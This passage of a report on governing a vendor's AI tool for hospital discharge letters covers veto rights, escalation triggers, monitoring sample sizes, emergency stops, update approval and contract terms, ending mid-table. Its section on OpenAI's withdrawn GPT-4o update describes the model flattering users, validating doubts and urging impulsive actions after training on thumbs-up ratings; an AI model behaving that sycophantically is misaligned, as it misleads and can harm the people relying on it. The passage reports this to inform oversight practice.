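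If the vendor always knows which version it prefers (e = 1) and the hospital group learns enough in 30% of cases (E = 0.3), the vendor's choice prevails in the other 70%, even though the hospital group has the formal right to refuse every time. Better testing is most useful when the two sides want different things. Raising E from 0.3 to 0.6 adds only 0.03B if α is 0.9, but 0.24B if α is 0.2.

In the model, an agent that expects the principal to overrule it has less reason to look for good projects, so close supervision can reduce initiative. Similarly, a vendor that expects a hospital to use its veto might put less effort into improving the tool for that hospital. The vendor might also respond by testing more carefully to avoid an embarrassing refusal.

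Lerner and Merges describe a case in which formal authority achieved very little. In 1978 the drug-delivery company ALZA was nearly out of cash and gave the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy almost total control in return for an alliance. Ciba-Geigy received a super-majority on the joint board that approved research projects and eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's own board. ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions. Frustrated, Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance in 1981. A hospital group with a full veto over changes could also be bypassed if the vendor's engineers decided that a change was too small to mention.

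### How much harm a veto prevents

Suppose that 10% of the vendor's proposed updates would harm the hospital group's patients, and that the hospital group's own testing detects the harm in 30% of those. Out of 100 proposed updates, the hospital group vetoes three harmful ones, and seven other harmful ones go live despite its veto power. In general, the share of proposed updates that are harmful and go live is p × (1 − d), where p is the share of proposed updates that are harmful and d is the share of harmful ones that the deployer detects.

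Now suppose the vendor also shares its test results for each ward, and these expose half of the harmful updates that the hospital group would have missed. Detection rises to 65%, and the harmful updates that go live fall from 7% to 3.5% of all updates. Sharing the results prevents slightly more harm than the veto did when the hospital group had only its own tests, but only because the group can still veto updates. If it couldn't, and the vendor ignored its objections, all ten harmful updates would go live however good the testing was.

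The hospital group's veto looks worse once false alarms are counted. If the group also wrongly rejects 5% of the 90 harmless updates, it blocks 4.5 of them on average. With its original tests, it would block only three harmful ones, so 40% of its vetoes would be correct. The vendor would have some grounds to complain, especially if one of the rejected updates fixed a security hole.

These sums unrealistically treat every harmful update as equally bad. A test that catches 30% of harmful updates may be valuable if those updates omit allergies, but nearly useless if they only write dates awkwardly.

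### The argument for a deployer's veto on safety

The case for giving the hospital group a veto rests on five premises:

1. An update can improve a tool on average and make it more dangerous in one setting.
2. The hospital group can notice some of this danger when the vendor can't, because it has the patients' records and the doctors' corrections.
3. The vendor saves money by moving every customer to the same version, while patients bear much of the harm if that version is worse for them.
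4. Keeping the old version for a few weeks usually does less harm than releasing a faulty new one.
5. If nobody has the right to stop an update, the vendor decides in practice, because it runs the servers.

Therefore, the hospital group should be able to stop an update to its own service on safety grounds.

A vendor would probably accept that averages can hide a bad result on one ward and that it controls its own servers, but object to the cost of letting hospitals veto updates. If each of a thousand hospitals could refuse an update, the vendor might have to maintain dozens of old versions, each with its own faults. The usual reply is to limit how long the veto lasts and apply it only to the hospital group's own service. That works if the vendor can run a separate version for one customer. It may not be possible if a filter is part of a shared system, in which case the hospital group would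 need a right to suspend the tool instead.

The vendor could also argue that keeping the old version may be riskier, because the old version may be the one that deletes drug names or lets an attacker read patients' letters. This is correct and calls for an exception. The vendor should be allowed to release an urgent security fix immediately, provided that it tells the hospitals what it changed and they can stop using the tool if the fix causes trouble. But a fix for a clinical fault may introduce a new fault, so the committee should hold an urgent meeting about it.

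A veto is still useful to a hospital group that seems a poor judge of updates because it detects only 30% of the harmful ones. The group can block those it detects, and the vendor can raise the detection rate by sharing its test results. Without access to those results, though, a veto is much less useful than it appears. A hospital group that can negotiate for either a veto or access, but not both, should think hard before choosing the veto, particularly if the vendor has a good record of responding to evidence.

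A vendor might worry that a customer could block an update in bad faith to win a discount, since almost any complaint can be presented as a safety complaint. The committee's charter can require the customer to give written reasons and evidence for a veto, and let the vendor take the facts to an outside expert. The old version would stay in place during the expert's review, so a dishonest veto could still delay the update, but only briefly.

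Finally, a right to keep the old version lets the hospital group respond to a modest fault in an update without switching off the tool. The vendor can argue that the power to switch it off is already a veto, which is true for a severe fault. But the threat isn't credible for a modest one, because doctors would have to go back to writing every letter themselves, and that might create more errors than the update would.

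The argument justifies a veto over updates that the vendor can withhold from one customer and that don't fix an urgent problem, but not over what other customers receive. It also leaves open who pays if the hospital group approves an update and a patient is harmed.

### Rules for the hospital example

The invented charter left disagreements to Annex C. A version that follows from this argument might read:

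1. **Ordinary decisions.** Each side has one vote, and both have to agree. The minutes name any member who objects and give the reason.
2. **Default.** A major update stays out until the committee approves it, for no longer than the period in Annex B.
3. **Safety veto.** The hospital group can stop a major update to its own service during that period if it gives written reasons and its evidence.
4. **Urgent security fixes.** The vendor can release these immediately and has to tell every member the same day.
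5. **Final say.** The hospital group decides which wards use the tool and how doctors check the drafts, and can suspend the tool at any time. The vendor decides how to run its servers and what it offers other customers.
6. **Disputed facts.** Either side can put a question of fact to a named outside evaluator, who has access to both sides' records and answers within five working days.
7. **Everything else.** The chief executives have five working days to agree. If they can't, the existing arrangements continue and either side can start the contract's formal dispute procedure.
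8. **Limits.** No decision under this annex can change the contract or impose a cost that it doesn't already provide for.

The vendor would probably resist the third rule most and might ask for a higher fee in return, which would be normal. Lerner and Merges report that when the biotech company Repligen negotiated with the drugmaker Eli Lilly in 1992, both wanted control of manufacturing. Repligen got control unless it ran into severe difficulties with regulators, and the companies adjusted the payments to match. Repligen accepted a royalty of 5% of the sales price, lower than it had first expected, and Lilly agreed to buy the drug from it at about 15% of the sales price, which was more than Repligen thought the drug would cost to make.

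## Which risks reach the committee, and how fast

Rules for settling disagreements are useful only if problems reach the committee. In the invented hospital group, a doctor who notices that the faulty filter has dropped a drug name may correct the draft without reporting the error. The charter has to specify what people must report, to whom and how soon.

Most of the evidence on this is advice from guidance for American hospitals, a model contract, and a paper on how AI companies should handle incidents. None of it tests whether the recommended rules prevent harm. Surveys and hospital leaders' comments give some idea of how much monitoring hospitals do. All figures for the hospital group are invented.

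### Who notices first

| Risk | Who will probably notice first | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to a person | The deployer, or someone outside both organisations | A family doctor prescribes penicillin because the letter left out an allergy |
| Falling accuracy | Either side, depending on the cause | Drafts get worse after the hospitals adopt a new template for nursing notes |
| Uneven performance across groups | The deployer, if it breaks down its results | Letters about children get worse while the average improves |
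| Security incident | Usually the vendor | An intruder reads draft letters on the vendor's servers |
| Use outside the agreed purpose | Usually the deployer | A clinic starts writing referral letters with the tool |
| Fault at another customer | The vendor | A hospital elsewhere reports missing drug names |

The committee may be slow to learn of harm, because the patient has gone home and the family doctor works for neither the vendor nor the deployer. Printing an address for reporting mistakes on every letter would cost almost nothing.

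The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American healthcare organisations, suggests monitoring accuracy by tracking how often users override a tool. In the hospital group, that means counting doctors' corrections. A drop in corrections is hard to interpret because the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them carefully. Someone other than the doctor who signs the letter therefore needs to compare a sample of drafts with the patients' records.

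The guide also recommends comparing results by age, gender, race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. The hospitals hold most of that information and the vendor may hold none of it, so the vendor could miss a gap in results between groups even if it monitored the tool closely.

Staff may not report their own unapproved uses of AI. At a July 2026 meeting of about 50 health executives, academics and sponsors, a moderator asked who would be tempted to use a favourite personal AI tool at work if they could get away with it, and almost everyone raised a hand (Digital Health Insights, *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch*, 2026). A joint committee that wants to hear about the referral letters should make it easy for staff to ask for permission.

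The hospital group can't discover a fault at another customer by checking its own letters, but it could learn of one through a shared reporting network. In 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes industry, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It encourages hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially to an independent organisation that can share the lessons. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has since opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such a network helps identify patterns across many hospitals, but the vendor can warn its own customers sooner. The contract should require it to do so without naming the hospital that reported the fault.

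### Three kinds of trigger

An escalation trigger spares busy doctors from judging whether a problem is worth reporting. It can be a single event, a measured threshold or a planned review. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide recommends reporting material incidents to a governance committee, retesting a tool when its performance drifts past a set limit, and reassessing it at fixed intervals, such as every year.

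The faulty filter shows why one kind isn't enough. Suppose staff compare 400 randomly chosen drafts a month with the patients' records. The filter damages one draft in 500, so the sample will include at least one damaged draft in about 55% of months. If the charter makes any missing allergy a reportable event, a single case is enough to start an investigation.

A threshold would work badly here. If the filter raises the share of drafts with a serious error from 1% to only 1.2%, an alarm set at 10 errors in 400 drafts would go off in about one month in 40. Thresholds are better for detecting a broad decline, in which no single mistake stands out.

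A planned review might catch the fault another way, because the vendor's monthly list of changes would include the new filter setting. Reviews also let members raise problems that nobody thought to write into the charter.

The event trigger should cover near misses, which Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance recommends treating like other patient safety events. A doctor who restores a missing allergy before signing has protected that patient, but the next doctor may not notice a similar omission.

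O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, advise AI companies to set triggers and name decision-makers before anything goes wrong. Their paper is about catastrophic risks from the most capable models, but the advice makes sense for a hospital too, because a hospital and its vendor can more easily agree that eight errors are too many before they know who is responsible for them.

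### What a monthly check can catch

With 400 drafts and a normal serious error rate of 1%, staff would find four errors in an average month. Chance alone will sometimes produce seven or eight, so the committee has to choose an alarm level that balances false alarms against missed problems. The probability that the alarm sounds is:

**the sum, for every k from c to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)**

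Here n is the number of drafts that staff check, p is the true error rate and c is the number of errors that sets off the alarm. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k drafts out of n. The formula assumes that an error in one draft doesn't make an error in another more likely.

| Drafts checked each month | Alarm level | Months with a false alarm (true rate 1%) | Months in which the alarm sounds (true rate 2%) | Average wait for the alarm at 2% |
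| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 10 errors | 0.8% | 28% | 3.5 months |
| 400 | 8 errors | 5.0% | 55% | 1.8 months |
| 1,600 | 27 errors | 0.7% | 84% | 1.2 months |

An alarm set at 10 errors in 400 drafts rarely sounds by mistake, but the committee would take 3.5 months on average to learn that the error rate had doubled. A doubled rate adds 100 drafts with serious errors every month, so about 350 extra bad drafts would accumulate before the committee found out, compared with about 120 with the larger sample. Doctors will correct many of them before signing, though nobody can be sure how many.

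Lowering the alarm threshold from 10 to 8 nearly doubles the chance of catching the problem and requires no extra checking. Most hospitals should accept the drawback, which is a false alarm about once every 20 months that would require a committee meeting and a few hours of investigation.

The larger sample is better still, but it takes much longer to check. If each comparison with a patient's record takes ten minutes, 400 checks take about 67 hours a month and 1,600 take about 267, more than one full-time job.

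None of these alarms is much use for detecting a problem in a single ward. Suppose 40 of the 400 drafts come from the children's ward and the serious error rate there rises from 1% to 5%, while the other wards stay the same. The group-wide alarm at 10 errors would sound in only about 6% of months. A separate alarm at three errors among the ward's 40 drafts would sound in about 32%, with false alarms in fewer than 1%. Checking more of the ward's letters would improve detection, and is probably a better use of staff time than checking more letters from all wards.

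### When the vendor's clock starts

The hospital group depends on prompt notice of risks that the vendor sees first. In *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, Bridge, Costales and colleagues drafted a clause on such notice as part of a model AI contract that the Intellectual Property Owners Association, an American trade association, published in July 2026. They wrote the contract from the customer's point of view and expect vendors to resist parts of it.

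The clause requires the vendor to notify the customer of an actual or reasonably suspected security incident within 24 hours of discovering it. If the vendor won't agree, the fallback is 72 hours after the vendor confirms the event.

Starting the notice period at confirmation instead of discovery matters more than lengthening it from 24 hours to 72. Suppose a vendor engineer has good reason to suspect an intruder at 9 a.m. on 1 March, and the vendor takes ten days to confirm it. The first version requires notice by 9 a.m. on 2 March, when the tool will have drafted about 330 more letters. The fallback lets the vendor wait until 9 a.m. on 14 March, when the tool will have drafted about 4,300 more. A slower investigation would postpone the deadline further, and if the investigation were inconclusive, the hospitals might never hear about the suspicion.

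Bridge and colleagues see this problem and advise a customer that accepts the fallback to insist on preliminary notice as soon as the vendor suspects something, with confirmed details to follow within 72 hours. They add that a customer may have its own legal deadlines for reporting a breach. Early notices will include false alarms, but a short message marked "unconfirmed" does little harm if the hospitals know how to treat it.

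Even a reporting deadline that runs from "discovery" can be disputed, because a vendor might claim it discovered the incident only when its lawyers heard about it. A charter can instead start the reporting period when any employee or subcontractor of the vendor first has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident.

The clause covers only security. Its definition of an AI security incident includes prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that make a model misbehave, and one customer's data leaking into another's results. The vendor would have no duty under this clause to mention a badly adjusted filter that deletes drug names, because that is neither an attack nor a leak. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide is more helpful because it covers model failures and wrong outputs as well as security breaches. It suggests notice within two to 24 hours, depending on severity.

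The model contract deals with accuracy separately. The customer and vendor fill in accuracy targets, and monthly reports are due within 15 days of the month's end. If accuracy fell on 1 June, the customer might not learn of it until 15 July. The contract also measures accuracy on an agreed set of test cases, which could miss a decline that began with the hospitals' new nursing template.

### From the ward to the chief executives

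In the invented charter, risks go from the doctor or engineer to the named managers, then to the committee and finally to the chief executives. The Digital Medicine Society similarly recommends a named "model steward" and a board for AI safety and performance.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide advises grading incidents by harm to patient safety, exposure of private data, disruption to operations, regulatory consequences and damage to reputation. A joint committee should give patient safety priority over the others. Otherwise, an embarrassing but harmless letter could reach the chief executives before a report of an omitted allergy.

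The charter left the list of urgent events to Annex A. It might read:

| Trigger | First report | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool may have contributed to harm, or a dangerous error has left the hospital in a letter | Anyone tells both managers at once | The committee meets the same day, and both chief executives are on the phone list |
| A doctor finds a missing allergy or wrong medicine before signing | The doctor reports it by the end of the shift | The managers look for similar cases within one working day, and a second case requires an urgent meeting |
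| Staff find eight serious errors in the monthly 400, or three in the children's ward's 40 | The analyst tells both managers the same day | The committee meets within two working days |
| Either side suspects a security incident | Its manager tells the other within 24 hours of the first suspicion | The committee holds an urgent meeting by phone |
| Another customer reports a fault that could affect the hospitals | The vendor tells the hospitals within 24 hours | The managers check for it, and call an urgent meeting if patients may be at risk |
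| Someone uses the tool for another kind of letter | Either manager tells the other by the next working day | That use stops until the committee considers it at its monthly meeting |
| Three months have passed since the last full review | The chair puts it on the agenda | The committee reviews trends, results by ward and the triggers themselves |

Two further rules would make the ladder harder to block. If a manager doesn't respond within the time limit, the person who reported the problem could go straight to any committee member. Either side could also call an urgent meeting without the other first agreeing that the event is serious, since deciding that is one purpose of the meeting.

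The vendor and deployer should practise using the escalation ladder. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends joint exercises in which the hospital and vendor talk through an imagined incident. An exercise held outside business hours would also show whether the vendor's emergency number works then.

### Stopping the tool and starting it again

Even a committee that can meet the same day is too slow for some emergencies, so each side should have a named person on duty who can stop the tool at once, without asking the other side or calling a meeting. The hospitals' person might stop it after seeing several wrong doses in one evening, and the vendor's might do so after finding an intruder on the servers.

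The vendor and the hospitals also each need a way to cut off the system without the other's help. The vendor can shut down the service, and the hospitals can remove access to it from their records system. If the hospitals can only phone the vendor and ask for a shutdown, they have a much weaker safeguard, particularly at night.

Stopping the tool by mistake does real but limited harm. If writing a letter without the tool takes ten minutes longer, the group's 200 doctors would each lose about 17 minutes a day. That is acceptable for a few hours, but over several weeks it would become a burden, and tired doctors make mistakes too. The person who stops the tool should have to give a reason the same day, and neither employer should punish someone for a reasonable decision that turns out to be wrong.

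Less drastic measures may be enough. O'Brien and colleagues describe vendor options ranging from blocking particular users and limiting how often people can use a model to switching off features, banning certain uses and shutting the model down. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide gives a similar sequence for hospitals and advises planning for how care will continue at every stage. The hospital group could, for instance, suspend the tool only on the children's ward, or let it draft everything except the list of medicines. But if the person on duty can't tell how far a fault extends, suspending the tool entirely is safer.

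Because the vendor can stop the tool, the hospitals risk losing it without warning on a busy day. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies tell customers in advance that restrictions may be necessary and plan fallback options with them. For the hospital group, the fallback would be an ordinary letter template and enough doctors who still know how to use it.

A reasonable suspicion justifies stopping the tool, but before restarting it the committee should know what went wrong, see tests of the repair, and have a plan to check more letters than usual for a few weeks. It should also know which faulty letters were sent, because stopping the tool doesn't help patients whose family doctors have already received one.

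If the repair is a rollback, which the committee's update procedure should cover, the old version still needs a short test. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends testing it in the current environment. The hospitals may have changed their templates or record system since they last used that version.

Both sides should have to agree to a restart. The vendor shouldn't have to run a system it believes is unsafe, and the hospitals shouldn't have to use one. Under Annex C, "existing arrangements continue" when the chief executives can't agree. After an emergency stop, that could mean either that the tool stays off or that it comes back on, so the charter should specify in Annex C that it stays off. If the stop was an obvious mistake, one member from each side can lift it in an urgent phone meeting within the hour.

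### What hospitals say about the burden

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI ask hospitals to keep testing and monitoring AI tools after launch, including for bias, and to settle monitoring duties in the contract. They also want clear communication channels between vendors and the people who monitor a tool, so that a model change can prompt an unscheduled check.

One recommendation is to match the monitoring effort to the risk. Hospitals should check tools that influence clinical decisions more often, and can check administrative or documentation tools periodically. A discharge-summary tool is a documentation tool, but a family doctor may prescribe from its letters, so its consequences are closer to those of a tool that influences clinical decisions.

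Many hospitals consider even this too much. Healthcare Innovation's *AI Vendors Weigh in on Governance and Regulatory Issues* (2025) quotes Troy Bannister, chief executive of Onboard AI, as saying that hospitals' "No. 1 pushback" was that they couldn't monitor every tool. His account is second-hand, and his company sells monitoring. He added that most current uses are low-risk and that professionals read every output. The discharge tool fits that description, but the filter's fault is too rare for any one doctor to see a pattern.

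Others with less to sell agree that monitoring takes a lot of resources. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) call continuous monitoring perhaps one of the guidance's most resource-intensive elements. They add that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that smaller hospitals are more likely to buy standard products and trust the vendor's assurances. At the July 2026 meeting that Digital Health Insights covered, Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, argued that no health system can monitor all the AI that vendors are adding to their products. She expects hospitals to choose vendors partly by who will do the monitoring.

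The US government's health technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, mostly software that estimates something like a patient's risk. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 82% assessed it for accuracy, 74% assessed it for bias, and 79% monitored it after launch, but ASTP found that fewer hospitals ran these checks on all or most of their models. Palmieri and colleagues cite other research with lower figures for checks on a hospital's own data, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. Letters are harder to check than risk scores because a person usually has to read them.

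The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their tools, partly because hospitals can't easily find flaws in a "black box". It adds that some rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor them. MedTech Dive reports that the American College of Surgeons also wants vendors, not clinicians, to do the monitoring.

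There is a good case for making vendors pay for more of the monitoring, but they can't do all of it without patients' records. The hospital association also asked the regulator to exempt administrative tools and clinical decision support from its monitoring standards for medical devices. A hospital may therefore need to write a vendor's duties for a tool like this one into the contract.

Accreditation does not require hospitals to follow the guidance, Palmieri and colleagues wrote, but courts may consider it when judging whether a hospital took reasonable care. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification that assesses hospitals' governance and monitoring but does not certify individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hackensack Meridian Health was the first health system to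 earn it, Hughes (2026) reported in August in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*. Hackensack Meridian is a large network with years of experience in AI governance, so its success is a poor guide to what a 60-bed hospital can manage.

Small hospitals could share the work. Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of organisations should each repeat the same evaluation. If 16 hospitals used the same version of the discharge tool and each checked 100 drafts a month, they would have 1,600 checks in total. At the invented group's error rates, if the rate doubled at all 16 hospitals, they would have an 84% chance each month of noticing. Each hospital would need about 17 hours a month for this, and would still have to look for faults that affected only its own patients.

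## How a major model update is approved

In the invented hospital example, the vendor may change its discharge tool every week, and a joint committee can't study every change. So the committee's charter has to separate major updates, which need approval before they take effect, from smaller changes, which need only notice.

The evidence on how to approve a major model update consists of a model contract, model vendors' published policies, American guidance on medical devices, and one company's account of an update it withdrew. None of it compares deployers that approve updates with deployers that don't. All figures for the hospital group are invented.

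### What makes an update major

A charter could define a major update by its version number, by the size of the technical change, by the measured change in the tool's behaviour, or by a change in the permitted use. Three invented changes show how these tests differ:

- **Shorter advice.** The vendor adds one line telling the tool to keep follow-up advice brief, and letters stop listing the symptoms that should bring a patient back to hospital.
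- **Security fix.** The vendor urgently closes a hole through which an outsider could read draft letters.
- **New model.** The vendor moves the tool to a new model with a better average score.

| Test | Shorter advice | Security fix | New model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version number | Probably not major | Probably not major | Major |
| Technical size | Not major | Usually not major | Major |
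| Measured behaviour | Major, if the test cases cover warning symptoms | Major only if the fix alters the letters | Major if enough letters change, even when the average improves |
| Permitted use | Not major | Not major | Not major, unless the vendor also adds new uses |

Version numbers are easy to check, but the vendor chooses them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. All five kept the name GPT-4o.

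In the model contract by Bridge and colleagues, the duty to give notice depends on the technical size of the change. Their examples of a material change are a different underlying model, significant retraining, a new architecture and a change in the vendor's own licences. The examples don't include a one-line instruction such as the one for shorter advice.

Measured behaviour comes closest to what matters to patients, but someone has to test a change before knowing whether it needs further testing. The vendor could do this by automatically running 500 stored cases after every change, however small. The tool may also write the same letter differently on different days, so the hospitals need to know how often two runs of the old version differ. If they list different medicines in three letters out of 500, three such differences between the old and new versions are not a reason for concern.

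A change in permitted use can be major even if the software barely changes. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, gives a hypothetical example in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Software that helps a primary care clinician assess skin lesions would need a new application before the manufacturer could offer it directly to patients.

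The hospital group should probably ignore version numbers and combine the other tests. An update would be major if it replaced or retrained the model, if it changed more letters in the automatic check than the old version's variation would explain, or if it extended the tool to new users, patients or kinds of letter. Either side could also declare a change major. The security fix would still fall under the charter's existing exception for urgent fixes, but the vendor would run the automatic check the same day.

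### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows that quantitative tests can miss important behaviour. The update made the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

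Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard test sets, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. The test-set results were generally good and the users seemed to like the update, but some of the staff thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the staff's concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

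The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI started the release, and completed it on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April.** After two days of monitoring, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

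OpenAI initially explained that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

This is the company's own account, written within days, and it concerns a consumer chatbot with no deployer's committee to consult. Still, a hospital could easily make the same mistake. Doctors might rate shorter letters highly because they are quicker to sign, and nobody would notice from the ratings that the letters no longer listed warning symptoms.

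OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the A/B results look good. It had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Among other lessons, OpenAI said it learned that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is another reason to run the automatic check on every change.

### From notice to rollback

An approval procedure for the hospital group could have eight steps.

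1. **Notice.** The vendor describes the change, the reason for it and the planned date. It lists everything in the release, including changes to filters and instructions.

2. **The vendor's evidence.** The vendor tests the complete release, because changes that are harmless separately may not be harmless together. It reports its testers' doubts as well as their scores. The FDA guidance recommends comparing a modified device with both its last version and the original. That second comparison catches slow decline. If the committee tolerates a loss of one percentage point per update, five updates that each lose half a point would all pass, but accuracy would be 2.5 points lower than when the hospitals accepted the tool.

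3. **A regression test on the hospitals' own cases.** Staff run the old and new versions on the same past cases, and doctors judge the drafts without knowing which version wrote them. The hospitals keep these cases away from the vendor, since a model tuned on the test cases would get a flattering score. FDA recommends a similar separation between test data and training data. The hospitals also need to replace some cases every year as patients and templates change.

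4. **A trial beside the old version.** For two weeks the new version drafts every live letter too, but doctors see and sign only the old version's drafts. This produces about 4,700 pairs. A simple program can pick out the pairs whose medication lists differ, so staff don't have to read the rest. The program will miss any error that both versions make, but such an error is no reason to prefer the old version.

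5. **The decision.** The committee approves the update, rejects it, approves it with conditions or asks for more evidence. As with escalation triggers, it should set its pass marks before it sees the results.

6. **A staged release.** One hospital that writes about 5% of the letters gets the new version first. OpenAI's release reached everyone in about a day, which left little time to learn from the first users.

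7. **A watch period.** Staff check more letters than usual. At the normal rate of 400 a month, they would check only about 27 in two days. If the new version put a medication error in 12 of every 1,000 letters, those 27 would include one or more such errors only about 28% of the time. Staff would have to check about 250 letters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

8. **Rollback.** The vendor keeps the old version ready until the watch period ends, and the committee decides in advance which findings will bring it back. If a rollback took 24 hours, as OpenAI's did, the tool would draft about 330 more letters in the meantime. The hospitals may therefore want to suspend the tool until the old version returns.

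The regression test and the trial make up most of the work. A hospital that has the resources for only one should choose the regression test, because it can prepare that test before the vendor gives notice of an update.

### A worked decision

In this example, the hospital group tests another new version on 1,000 past cases. Doctors count a draft as right only if it contains no errors, however small. The old version's drafts are right in 940 cases and the new version's in 955.

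| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Old version right** | 920 | 20 | 940 |
| **Old version wrong** | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| **Total** | 955 | 45 | 1,000 |

The new version fixes 35 drafts but makes errors in 20 that the old version got right. In each of the other 945 cases, both versions were right or both were wrong, so those cases don't help the committee decide which version is better.

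If the versions were equally good, each of the 55 cases that changed would be as likely to be a fix as a new error, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 20, in either direction, is:

**2 × the sum, for every k from 35 to 55, of C(55, k) × (1/2)^55 = 0.058**

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 17, which just misses the usual 5% standard. The overall gain is probably real, but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to three percentage points.

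The picture changes when the committee separates medication lists from everything else:

| Part of the letter | Fixes | New errors | Net change | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medication lists | 3 | 12 | 9 more errors | 3.5% |
| Everything else | 32 | 8 | 24 fewer errors | 0.02% |
| Whole letter | 35 | 20 | 15 fewer errors | 5.8% |

The new version is almost certainly better at most of the letter and probably worse at medication lists. The committee can rely on the 3.5% figure only if it decided to check medication lists before seeing the results. If it had searched ten unrelated parts of the letter for a decline, it would have had about a 30% chance of finding a split this uneven in at least one of them, even if nothing had changed.

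Across 10,000 letters a month, these results would mean 90 more drafts with a wrong medication list but 240 fewer with other errors, or 150 fewer faulty drafts overall. The new version does more harm than good if the average medication error is more than about 2.7 times (240 ÷ 90) as bad as the average error elsewhere. Many doctors would probably put the ratio much higher, since most of the other errors are things like a muddled date.

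The committee has at least five options:

| Option | Faulty drafts in 10,000, if the test results hold | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve the update | 450 | 90 more drafts have a wrong medication list |
| Reject it | 600 | Patients lose the improvements |
| Test 1,000 more cases first | 600 during the delay | Doctors have to judge another 2,000 drafts |
| Approve it, with a pharmacist checking every medication list | 450, but the pharmacist corrects many before they leave | At two minutes a letter, the checks take about 333 hours a month |
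| Use the new version for the text and the old one for the medication list | 360 | The vendor has to run both, and joining them may cause new errors |

The last option is best if the vendor can build it, though the combined tool would need its own regression test. If the vendor can't, the committee should reject the update and ask the vendor to fix the medication lists. More testing would make the answer clearer. If another 1,000 cases brought the medication totals to 6 fixes and 24 new errors, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 700 times. But the committee doesn't need that much certainty to keep a version that doctors already know how to check.

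### What a contract can promise

The committee can reject an update only if the hospitals have a right to stay on the old version. The model contract by Bridge and colleagues gives the customer four protections:

- The vendor may not make changes that cause a material degradation in any service level or accuracy target.
- If a proposed change is reasonably likely to cause one, the vendor has to give written notice in advance. The customer can then reject the change and stay on the earlier version, or end the affected part of the contract without penalty.
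- Version pinning lets the customer keep a particular model version for at least 12 months after its general release.
- After that, the vendor can withdraw the version with 90 days' written notice.

The 12 months and the 90 days are in square brackets to show that the parties should adapt them. Bridge and colleagues suggest 24 months for uses that need extensive validation and six months where a customer cares more about getting improvements quickly. They expect vendors to object that old versions are expensive to maintain, and advise customers to confirm that a vendor is technically able to keep a specific version.

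These terms would help the hospital group, but they have gaps. Overall accuracy rose from 94% to 95.5% in the worked example, so an overall accuracy target would show no degradation, and the hospitals would need a separate target for medication lists. The right to reject a change also depends on someone recognising in advance that the change is likely to cause harm, and the vendor may honestly believe that it won't.

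Pinning prevents changes to the model but perhaps not to the software around it. The contract's definition of the model covers its weights, architecture and "inference logic". A filter that edits finished drafts looks more like one of the "post-processing components", which belong to the wider service. A vendor could therefore release the filter that deletes drug names without changing the pinned model. The ban on material degradation covers the whole service, so the hospitals need that clause as well as the pinning clause.

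The 12-month pinning period starts when the vendor releases a version, not when a customer adopts it. A hospital that spends the first three months choosing a tool and the next three testing it would have only six months left. One clause of the contract requires the vendor to notify the customer "promptly" of material changes, and another refers to "reasonable advance notice." A hospital should replace both phrases with a number of days.

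National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) argues that a model whose outputs have degraded or materially changed is functionally impaired even if it is always available. An ordinary uptime guarantee wouldn't compensate the hospitals for a month of bad medication lists. The article also advises stating in the contract whether the model is dedicated to one customer or shared, which largely determines how much the customer can rely on the other promises.

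### How long vendors keep old models

The discharge tool's vendor may rent its model from a larger company. It could then promise the hospitals no more stability than that supplier provides. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic (in *Model deprecations*) and Amazon Web Services (in *Model lifecycle*) publish their policies for retiring models.

| Company | Minimum notice | How long a model lasts | Exceptions |
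| --- | --- | --- | --- |
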